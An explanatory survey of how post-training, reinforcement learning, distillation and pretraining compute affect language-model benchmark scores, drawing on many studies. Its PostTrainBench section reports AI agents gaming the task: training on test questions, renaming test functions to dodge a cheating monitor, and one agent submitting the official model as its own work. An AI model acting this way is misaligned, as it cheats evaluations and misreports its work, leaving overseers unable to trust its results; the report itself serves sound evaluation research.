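Qwen's gains on MATH-500 might also come from test problems in its training data. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct 3.8%. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random or wrong rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

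Shao and colleagues' AIME results fit this explanation. On the 2024 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On the 2025 questions, which postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. But each set has only 30 questions, and the two sets may differ in difficulty.

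Memorised answers can't explain all of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results, because it still solved familiar problems after researchers changed the numbers. However, it stopped writing code when they told the same problem as a different story. This pattern looks like heavy practice on problems with similar wording, which falls between training on the test task and contamination. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the reported contamination concerns evaluation sets such as MATH-500, and that the known training material for Qwen's maths models includes GSM8K, MATH and several similar collections.

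This limits how much we can conclude from Wang and Heckel's result, since equal training does not remove memorised answers. The base model may have caught up with its tuned versions on MATH-500 partly by recalling answers more consistently, without matching them on new problems. AIME 2025 is a better test in this respect, and Wang and Heckel included it, but they trained on it together with the 2024 questions.

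### Two checkpoints with the same score

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, autumn 2026) compared published checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, which are copies of the model saved during its training and so share the same architecture and size. The experiment used newly generated problems to avoid leaked answers. Two checkpoints each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic word problems, so an evaluator who saw only these scores would have had no reason to prefer either. After the same reinforcement learning with correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

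The model's response to random rewards changed late in training. At the end of ordinary pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, random rewards raised its score by an average of 4.3 points. The developer then moved to mid-training, in which a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused text replaces most of the web pages. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, about 0.1% more text, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points, because four of eight runs ended with scores between 59% and 77.5%.

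Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. Still, large gains from random rewards appeared only once mid-training had begun, so mid-training on task-focused text may help explain why some families respond to almost any reward. The experiment does not show that similar training would make a Llama model respond like Qwen.

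To separate the effect of the learner from the effect of the quality of its attempts, Mao and colleagues saved attempts from two checkpoints, one from just before mid-training and one from just after it began. They assigned the attempts random rewards and trained both checkpoints on exactly the same data, repeating each combination of checkpoint and saved attempts 16 times.

| Attempts written by | Checkpoint that learned from them | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
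|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of attempts. Both checkpoints learned from the same attempts, so stronger models do not gain more merely because they write better ones. The best results are far above the averages, so most runs must have gained little or lost ground, and reporting only the best run would be very misleading.

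In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Training without any real problems can hardly have taught the model arithmetic. It seems more likely to have strengthened a way of answering maths questions that the model already had. The researchers acknowledge that the change may be as superficial as a better way of choosing words.

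### Prompts, seeds and small tests

These results also depend on test conditions that papers often treat as minor details. Shao and colleagues measured the base model Qwen2.5-7B at 41.6% on MATH-500, while Yue and colleagues measured it at 34.5%. Different prompts and sampling methods probably explain the 7-point gap, since both groups tested the model without further training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is even more sensitive to test conditions. Shao and colleagues found that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise its score substantially.

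Such differences can create an apparent training gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen's base models score much lower when questions are in the official chat format. Reinforcement learning then raises the maths model's score, but largely to the level it had already reached without the format. A paper that tests the base model in the chat format would therefore credit training with an improvement that the tester could have achieved by omitting the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the starting scores used in several reinforcement learning papers, argue that a trained model should at least beat the base model with a few solved examples in its prompt, because adding examples requires no training.

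The seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, can matter as much as the prompt. It affects which attempts a model makes during training and which answers it gives in the test. Mao and colleagues ran training four times from the same checkpoint with correct rewards, and the final scores ranged from 61.5% to 90.5%. Two families trained once each could therefore differ by 29 points because of the seed alone.

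Small benchmarks add more noise. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points. For a model that solves about half of such questions, the 95% margin of error on a 30-question test is about 18 points either way. Wang and Heckel average 32 answers to each question, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the uncertainty from having only 30 questions.

### What equal tuning could mean

The easiest way to equalise the training recipe is to give every model the same problems, rewards and number of steps. But Shao and colleagues list several reinforcement learning methods that developers tested mainly or only on Qwen models, so using one of these on every family may favour Qwen. They recommend testing new methods on several families, and the later version of their paper suggests random rewards as a control. If random rewards give a model most of the same gain, the gain is poor evidence that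 the method taught it anything.

The alternative is to fix the budget and let each model have the training that suits it. Mao and colleagues define a quantity of this kind, which they call reachability:

Reach_B(θ) = the highest expected score that any allowed training procedure can achieve from model θ within budget B

This is close to elicited performance with a stated effort. "Expected" means that the evaluator reports the average over seeds rather than the luckiest run. The definition also requires the evaluator to say which procedures are allowed, for example whether those procedures may use correct answers or a teacher's solutions.

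Like any elicited score, a measured value is only a lower bound, and it will be closer to the true value for the family whose quirks the evaluator knows best. A small change to the reward can make a large difference. The instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B got worse when Shao and colleagues rewarded it for putting answers in a box. When they rewarded only boxed answers without Python code, it gained 8.9 points, because writing code had been hurting its performance. The same restriction eliminated the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which relies on writing code.

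Models also differ in how much tuning they have already had. According to Wang and Heckel, Hochlehnert and colleagues found in 2025 that further reinforcement learning brought little improvement to models already tuned on maths, while base models improved substantially. Shao and colleagues saw the same in models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Giving a tuned model and an untuned one the same additional reinforcement learning will therefore tend to shrink the gap between them. As with supervised task training, however, it evens out their preparation only if both have stopped improving.

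The choice of reward needs the most care when a model fails to respond to reinforcement learning. The OLMo checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining started at 2.5% and gained 4.3 points on average from random rewards, but 79.5 points when Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers. An evaluator who had tried only random rewards would have put its potential at about 7%, rather than the 82% it reached with rewards for correct answers.

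## Open-weight models retrained by other developers, and distillation

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, other teams can retrain the model and check how well the developer tuned it. If a team starts from the same base model and scores much higher than the official version, the developer left some of the model's potential unused. If the team can barely match the official version, the developer probably left little unused, at least on the tasks tested. These comparisons are less controlled than experiments that give every model the same training, because the teams differ in budget, data and aims. But they include larger models and commercial products, which the controlled experiments mostly leave out.

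### A second recipe for Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024 as both base and instruction-tuned models. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained the same base models with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. They used one group of tests to choose their data and settings, and did not look at scores on a second group of seven tests during development.

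| Average score | Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, development tests | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, unseen tests | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| 70 billion parameters, development tests | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| 70 billion parameters, unseen tests | 51.3 | 47.2 |

Tülu led Llama by about 2 points on the tests that had guided Tülu's development and trailed by 2 to 4 points on the others. That lead came mostly from two of the twelve development scores. At 70 billion parameters, Tülu was 11.8 points ahead on the safety score, which mainly rewards refusing harmful requests, and 16.4 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Averaged over the other ten development tests, the two models were within about half a point of each other at both sizes, although their scores on individual tests differed by as much as 9 points.

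An experiment by the Tülu team shows that training can raise a test score without improving the underlying skill. The public benchmark IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without a set of synthetic examples covering instruction following, maths and code. The model scored 72.8 on IFEval with the examples and 53.6 without them. On a similar test that the team had written with 52 new kinds of instruction, it scored 17.6 with the examples and 18.0 without them.

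The seven unseen tests were new to the Tülu team, but five were public benchmarks, and Lambert and colleagues could not tell whether Meta had used them to develop Llama. The Tülu team wrote the other two, so Meta can't have used them, and Llama led on both at both model sizes. One of these two may favour Llama because the 70-billion-parameter Llama, one of the models being compared, judges most of the answers. On the other, which uses new instructions, Llama led by 1.8 points at the smaller size and 6.7 at the larger.

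Answer format explains part of Tülu's deficit in maths. The Tülu models had learned to write answers in LaTeX, a typesetting notation that one of the development tests often requires. They also used LaTeX on the unseen maths test, where it interfered with their reasoning and with the automatic grading.

Another team, Nous Research, had tuned the same Llama models to make Hermes 3. At 70 billion parameters, Hermes scored 43.1 on the unseen tests, Tülu 47.2 and Meta's version 51.3. The scores spanned about 8 points even though all three models had the same pretraining.

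At 405 billion parameters, Tülu averaged 80.7 on the development tests, against 79.0 for Meta's version and 73.5 for Hermes. The Tülu team ran out of computing power after 75 steps of reinforcement learning, while the model's maths score was still rising, so a team with more computing power could probably have improved it further. In 2024, Meta's tuning left room for improvement on particular tests, but a capable outside team could not beat it on every test.

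### AI agents as the second developer

A more recent experiment, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), used AI agents instead of an outside team. Each agent received a base model, a benchmark, internet access, and ten hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. The agent had to find or write training data, choose a method and submit a trained model. It could not train on the test questions or substitute a different model. The experiment covered seven benchmarks and four base models from the Qwen, SmolLM and Gemma families, each with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

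| | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Base models, usual prompt | 7.5% |
| Base models, solved examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Official tuned versions | 51.1% |

The agents had far less computing power than the official developers, whose post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours. But their task was easier, because they trained a separate model for each benchmark, while an official model has to handle all seven and many other tasks.

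The average is easier to interpret once we know how Rank and colleagues weight the benchmarks:

weight = 1 / (official score − base score)

The weights are then scaled to add up to 1. A point on a benchmark where official tuning adds 80 points counts a quarter as much as a point on one where it adds 20. Each of the seven benchmarks therefore contributes equally to the 43.6-point gap between the base models and the official versions, and the share of that gap an agent closes is the unweighted average of its shares on the individual benchmarks.

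Opus 4.6 covered 36% of the distance overall. By benchmark, its share was 89% on function calling (writing a correctly formed command for a piece of software), 12% on competition maths and 9% on creative writing. Its share was 61% on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, but the agent's models scored only 25.5%, about the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The base models scored 8.5% because they often failed to give a usable answer.

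Much of the early gain therefore comes from teaching a model to answer in the right form. Putting solved examples in the prompt closed 24% of the gap without any training. Rank and colleagues expect scores of up to about 30% to be relatively easy to reach this way. They think getting close to the official versions probably takes distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only Claude models tried reinforcement learning.

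Some agents beat the official versions on a single benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma 3 4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google was building a general-purpose model, so the gap shows how much a narrow focus can add, not that the agent was better at post-training. The result also warrants some caution because the same agent repeatedly trained on this benchmark's test questions, which are published under the label "train". A language model checked every run for cheating, and flagged runs received only the base model's score. The 89% run presumably passed this check, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the check can miss violations.

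Cheating was common enough to matter for any such contest. Opus 4.6 received 12 flags for contamination in 84 runs, more than any other agent. In one case, it added a suffix to the names of test functions but left their code unchanged. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official tuned model as its own work.

Agents have improved quickly since then. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for newer agents on one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, which averaged 4.5% before training.

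| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol as trainer | Claude Opus 4.8 as trainer | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| Science (GPQA) | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| Health advice | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Writing (Arena-Hard) | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
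| Weighted average | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between the base model and the official version. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 36%, because the 36% is an average over four base models and some Qwen models respond unusually well to training. Still, 36.5% is higher than Rank and colleagues expected from better formatting alone. GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead on function calling and Opus 4.8 on writing, so the result of tuning depends heavily on the agent as well as the base model.

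PostTrainBench scores also depend on how the agent works. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised scores by giving agents more structure, such as an organised search for training data or explicit stages for planning and evaluation. The base model stayed the same, so a low score can reflect a weak trainer and does not show the limit of what the base model could learn.

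### Further training of a model that is already tuned

The Tülu team and the agents began with base models, but in August 2025 OpenAI published a study of what happens when someone trains a finished model further, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI was about to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, and wanted to estimate the worst that a skilled attacker could do with it. The researchers tried to raise a near-final version's scores in biology and cybersecurity as far as they could, then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers.

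Further training substantially raised many of the biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The released model scored zero on one set of questions because it always refused, so that score does not measure its knowledge. The retrained version did better on those questions than human experts, who scored about 20%. The released model did answer questions about finding errors in laboratory procedures, and there the retrained version still fell short of experts.

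The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the released version, reports o3 ahead on that test too. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average. With web browsing, it also scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model.

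In cybersecurity, further training made little difference. The score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and according to the model card it ended 3 points below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the scores, but none added more than four points. They point out that gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for tasks with tools. This fits the finding from maths that further reinforcement learning does much less for a tuned model than for a base model.

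Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a serious limitation in their comparison with other open-weight models. They did not have the capacity to give every comparison model the same training, so they tested the Chinese models without it and usually without the same tools. Their figures therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with those models. If gpt-oss scores 5 points higher after special training than another model without it, the gap might disappear once the other model had the same training.

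The unequal treatment is less of a problem for the question Wallace and colleagues set out to answer, which was whether releasing gpt-oss would make more dangerous capabilities available than existing open models already did. A rival that matches the retrained gpt-oss without the extra training must be at least as capable on that test. Two of the Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during the study, and OpenAI judged them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss in biology. The researchers concluded that the release might add a little to biological capabilities but would not advance the frontier substantially.

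The size of o3's lead is also uncertain. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that does not refuse, but they did not report giving it the additional biology training. Equal training could have widened its lead. OpenAI was judging its own product, although it had outside experts from METR, SecureBio and elsewhere review the method. The experts made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

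### A commercial model built on an open one

Cursor sells a coding assistant, so it has a strong reason to find out how far it can improve an open model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued the pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code, then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks inside its own product.

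The table shows scores from Cursor's harness, with the developers' own figures in brackets where Cursor gives them.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own benchmark) | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 | 66.5 (75.1) |

On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 closed 25 of the 28 points between the open model, Kimi, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and overtook Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 58.2. The improvement was smaller on public tests, and its size depends on whose figures are used. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which asks a model to fix faults in existing programs, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi did in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 higher than the score Moonshot reported for Kimi. Cursor describes the two models as similar on this test. On Terminal-Bench,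 Kimi is 24 points behind GPT-5.4 and Composer 2 is about 13 behind, according to the developers' own figures.

Cursor has a reasonable case for preferring its own benchmark, CursorBench. The tasks come from its engineers' actual work and have not been on the public web. A typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the instructions are shorter and vaguer. But Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same harness, on tasks chosen to resemble what its users do, so the model had practice that its competitors lacked. That practice is useful to Cursor's customers, but it makes CursorBench a poor basis for concluding that an open model has caught up with a closed one in general. Also, nobody outside the company can check the scores.

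We also can't credit the whole gain to post-training, because Cursor extended the pretraining too. To see how the two stages interact, Cursor gave three copies of a smaller Qwen coding model different amounts of additional pretraining, then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after pretraining also earned higher rewards after reinforcement learning. Cursor doesn't report Composer 2's score without the additional pretraining, so we don't know how much each stage contributed.

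The report adds a counterexample to Yue and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable without giving it new solutions. At Cursor, the average score and the score for the best of several attempts both rose throughout training. Cursor concludes that the model learned to solve a wider range of problems. The two results may both hold under their own conditions, because Cursor's training run was far larger and its tasks involve tools and feedback from running code.

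### How distillation works

All these teams can also draw on the output of stronger models. Even Tülu 3, with its fully published recipe, used preference data that set its own answers against those of other language models. Distillation makes such output the main lesson. A developer who wants a small model to solve word problems could proceed as follows:

1. Collect problems, either from existing sets or by asking a language model to write new ones.
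2. Have the stronger model, the teacher, write out a solution to each problem.
3. Discard solutions with wrong answers, if a program can check them.
4. Train the weaker model, the student, to reproduce the remaining solutions token by token.

In the original form of distillation, the developer owns the teacher and can see the probability it assigns to every possible next token. Training then reduces this quantity at each position in the text:

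loss = − Σ p_T(v) × log p_S(v)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens *v*. The teacher gives token *v* the probability p_T(v) and the student gives it p_S(v), and the loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. If the teacher continues a solution with "add" 70% of the time and "first" 30% of the time, the student learns that both are acceptable and that "add" is more common.

Someone who uses a closed model through its provider's service normally sees only the text. If the teacher wrote "add", that token is given probability 1 and every other token 0, so the loss reduces to −log p_S("add"). Training on this loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on machine-written text. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023) call it imitation, to distinguish it from distillation by someone who knows how the teacher was built. Most people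 now use "distillation" for both.

Learning from text alone gives the student less information per token, but a worked solution still shows the steps to the answer. A student that sees "one hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and 35 minutes more is 16:15" can learn to split a journey into hours and minutes, a method it would have to find for itself if it saw only the final answer, 16:15.

### Copied style and copied reasoning

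In 2023 many people believed that small open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT by learning from its answers. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 and Meta's first LLaMA models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Paid raters, who did not know which model wrote each answer, judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

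On benchmarks of general knowledge and coding, however, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and training them on more conversations did not help. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| | Base model | After broad imitation of ChatGPT | After imitation on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
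| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The imitation models had mostly learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, the best-trained imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, whether or not the content was correct. This probably explains why raters without expert knowledge were so impressed.

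Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a large capability gap separated open from closed models, and that better base models would do more to close it than further imitation. In their tests, moving to a larger LLaMA steadily raised benchmark scores. They also concluded that a company with a better base model can keep its lead, while one that relies on its own tuning data for an ordinary base model is easier to copy.

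Some of the benchmark results may reflect form more than knowledge. Natural Questions gives credit only for an answer that matches the key, so a model that has learned to chat may lose points on facts it knows. The researchers attribute the declines to a conflict between conversational training data and the style of the benchmarks. The gains in the last column may also reflect form more than knowledge. Training on 6,000 similar questions took the larger LLaMA from 20 to 27, most of the way to ChatGPT's 31. That few examples can't have contained many of the facts in the test, so the model probably learned mainly to give short answers from what it already knew. If a fair comparison requires equal training on the task, much of the gap to ChatGPT on this test came from a difference in preparation.

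Distillation of reasoning has had better results. When Wang and Heckel gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill and its base model equal reinforcement learning, the distilled model kept its lead in maths. If it had copied only R1's writing style, the base model should have caught up. Cai and colleagues' models also learned to solve a wider range of maths problems with help from a teacher's solutions.

These results conflict with the 2023 study less than they seem to. A method for solving one equation may help a student model solve thousands of others, while a fact about one city doesn't help it answer a question about another. A program can also remove wrong maths solutions before training, whereas nobody had checked the ChatGPT conversations for errors. The students started from better base models too. The R1-Distill model in the comparison was built on Qwen2.5-Math, which had been trained on a great deal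 of mathematics before it was given any teacher's solutions, while LLaMA was a general model from early 2023. We can't tell from these experiments how much each difference contributed.

The success with reasoning was also in mathematics, where the steps can be written down and the answer checked, so it doesn't show that distillation transfers capability in general. Gudibande and colleagues had themselves found that imitating one skill worked much better than imitating everything. A student model that solves equations as R1 does may still lack R1's knowledge of medicine or its ability to carry out a long task with tools.

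### Measuring distillation's share of the gap

If distillation works well in some fields, open-weight models may owe part of their progress to the closed models they trail, but how much is hard to measure. A closed developer can search its records for accounts that sent suspiciously many similar requests, and a rival's model may repeat the closed model's turns of phrase. Such evidence could show that the rival collected many answers, but not how many points they added to its benchmark scores, since the rival might have got most of the same improvement from its own models or from reinforcement learning.

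Developers can distill from their own models, so distillation is not evidence of copying from a competitor either. DeepSeek, for example, used R1 to improve V3. The improved model's scores in such cases reflect the developer's own earlier work. A rival can also get text from closed models indirectly, because people post their conversations with them on the web. Gudibande and colleagues collected all their broad imitation data from such public sources.

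Measuring the effect would require training two copies of one base model with the same effort, one with a closed model's solutions and the other without them. Suppose the copy trained without the solutions scores 50 on some test, the copy trained with them scores 58, and the closed model scores 70. Access to the closed model would then account for 8 of the 20 points between the copy trained without its solutions and the closed model, on that test and with that amount of training. Gudibande and colleagues' experiment is too old to measure this for current open-weight and closed models, and the R1-Distill comparison doesn't measure it because the teacher also had open weights.

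A student model that only imitates its teacher is also roughly limited to the teacher's level, as Gudibande and colleagues point out. Distillation could therefore help open-weight models stay close behind the frontier, but to move past it on a task, their developers would need another source of improvement, such as the reinforcement learning that Cursor applied to Kimi K2.5.

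## Statistical estimates from large collections of released models

Tülu 3 and Hermes 3 were two outside attempts at tuning the same Llama models. Public leaderboards list scores for thousands of fine-tuned open-weight models submitted by companies, research groups and hobbyists. Researchers can use these scores to estimate how much post-training adds, without training anything themselves, by measuring how far apart the scores are among models whose bases used similar amounts of pretraining compute.

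### How high tuned models reach at a given compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can expect after post-training, given a pretraining budget. They used about 5,000 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which closed in March 2025, and tested another 2,400 themselves. They assigned each tuned model the pretraining compute of its base model, so two versions of Llama 3 8B count as equal in compute even if one was tuned for an hour and the other for a month.

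For each benchmark, the researchers estimated a "capability boundary", the score that 98% of tuned models with a given pretraining compute do not exceed. They preferred this to the top score because the top score tends to rise when more people try, even if methods don't improve, and because a single outlier can set it. For example, a version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on the hardest problems in MATH, while the next best version of the same base model scored 8%. The researchers did not investigate the cause but mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked questions as possibilities.

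The boundary is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

q(z) = y_0 + L · σ(a + βz)

- z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute in FLOPs.
- q(z) is the boundary score at that compute.
- y_0 is the floor, and y_0 + L is the ceiling.
- a and β set where the curve rises and how steeply. β cannot be negative.

With invented values of y_0 = 0.1, L = 0.6, a = −46 and β = 2, the boundary is 0.40 at 10²³ FLOPs, 0.63 at 10²⁴ and 0.69 at 10²⁵.

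The researchers placed the curve near the top of the scores by penalising errors unequally. A model 10 points above the curve adds 9.8 to the total penalty, while a model 10 points below it adds 0.2. This 49-to-1 weighting puts the curve where about 2% of models are above it.

| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOPs |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70.0% |
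| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56.3% |
| MATH, hardest level | 53.9% |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 53.5% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.4% |

Each figure comes from a separate curve, so the table doesn't show that any single model could reach all six scores.

### Whether the boundary holds for later models

Zhang, Jin and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, fitted the curves on one period and checked them on the next. On MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR and BBH, the share of later models at or below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The share above the boundary could therefore be anywhere from zero to 4%, compared with the intended 2%. Averaged over all tasks and periods, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. On MATH, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many models from the second period exceeded the boundary fitted on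 the first.

The 2,400 additional models came out between April 2024 and March 2026. On most tasks, their best scores were still below the leaderboard's boundary. MATH was again the main exception, and the improvement there was mostly among models with a lot of pretraining compute. But many of the additional models had old bases. In the researchers' breakdown, only 171 of the 1,222 models with a named base came from newer bases, all of them small (Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 1B and SmolLM3 3B). The check is therefore better evidence about further tuning of old bases than about new pretraining.

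A second analysis used parameter count and release date instead of compute. Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the fitted boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Larger models kept a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro, and the researchers conclude that post-training does not remove it. The rise on MATH can't all be credited to post-training, however, because developers have also been pretraining small models on more text, which parameter count doesn't measure.

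### Where base models fall below the boundary

Zhang, Jin and colleagues then compared developers' official base models with the boundary for tuned models. The base models were close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. The researchers also compared each base model with its best tuned version, where they had one. Across the whole range of compute, tuning again added most on IFEval and MATH and much less on the other four benchmarks.

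A gap between two released models on IFEval or MATH could therefore easily come from tuning, while a large gap on MMLU-Pro more probably comes from pretraining. The MMLU-Pro gap may not reflect a difference in knowledge, though, because a base model trained on multiple-choice questions during pretraining will start closer to the boundary.

The scores of tuned models near the boundary rose fairly steadily with compute, whereas base models often scored lower than others with less compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential more reliably than it predicts the base model's score. This agrees with the controlled experiments, in which equal task training brought scores closer to a smooth function of compute. But part of the contrast comes from the method, because the fitted curve cannot fall (β cannot be negative) and any estimate that pools many tuned models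 will be smoother than a series of single base-model scores.

### Reading one model against the boundary

Llama 2 70B shows how to read a distance from the boundary. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, put its pretraining compute at 10^23.9 FLOPs and its MMLU-Pro score at 30.2% after correcting for guessing. The boundary uses uncorrected scores. With ten options per question, guessing gives 10%, so the uncorrected score is

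0.10 + 0.90 × 0.302 = 0.372

The boundary at 10²⁴ FLOPs is 56.3%, about 19 points above Llama 2 70B's score. The model used slightly less compute than that, so the boundary at its compute level is probably a point or two lower.

On MMLU-Pro, even the best tuned version of a base usually scores only a little higher than the base itself, so it would be a mistake to conclude that better tuning could have added 19 points. The models near the boundary probably come mostly from newer bases that used the same compute differently. For instance, Llama 3 8B had nearly as much pretraining compute as Llama 2 70B, and the leaderboard data include more than 600 tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, compared with a few dozen of Llama 2 70B.

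Most of the 19 points therefore probably reflect differences in pretraining, which may include both training on benchmark-like material and real progress. The best tuned version of Llama 2 70B itself would be a better guide to what tuning could add, although with so few attempts at tuning it, even that version might fall short of what the base model could do.

### Families that convert compute at different rates

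An earlier approach tried to describe all model families with one law. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families. They proposed that a few underlying capabilities determine the scores, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities:

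S_m ≈ θ_f · log C_m + ν_f

Here S_m is the capability of model m, and C_m is its pretraining compute. Family f has its own starting level, ν_f, and its own gain from each increase in compute, θ_f. S_m can be several numbers, one for each capability.

The researchers used principal component analysis to estimate the capabilities from the scores. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. However, many families have only three to five models, and a straight line often fits so few points well.

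Ruan and colleagues express a model's performance as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. If a model pretrained with 10²³ FLOPs performs as well as a Llama 2 model would with 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, its family is five times as efficient as Llama 2 at that level. This measure resembles the compute-equivalent gain, but it compares families instead of techniques.

Curves fitted only to weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two sets of agent tasks from its scores on simpler benchmarks. Predictions published for models that did not yet exist also held up on several tasks for later releases, including Llama 3.1 405B.

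Good predictions don't explain why one family is more efficient than another. Because the capabilities are combinations of benchmark scores, a family trained on multiple-choice questions and maths problems will appear to get more capability from each unit of compute. In response to Ruan's claim, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that training on the test task is a highly effective way to improve this kind of efficiency, and possibly the main one. After they fine-tuned Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 equally, the three families followed nearly the same line. The effect of such training may show up in a later component if it raises only one benchmark, but the method can't distinguish it from general capability if it raises most of them together.

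Other pretraining choices also affect efficiency. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, an analysis of 92 open base models, improved its predictions of benchmark scores by 3% to 28% in relative terms when it added features such as the data mix to model size and token count. Microsoft's Phi models were outliers in Ruan's data, probably because the compute figures leave out the computation other models used to generate Phi's synthetic training text. That computation may account for much of Phi's apparent efficiency.

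### Separating developers from their models

Mertens and colleagues used a regression on 809 models, mostly open-weight, to divide differences in MMLU-Pro scores among several causes:

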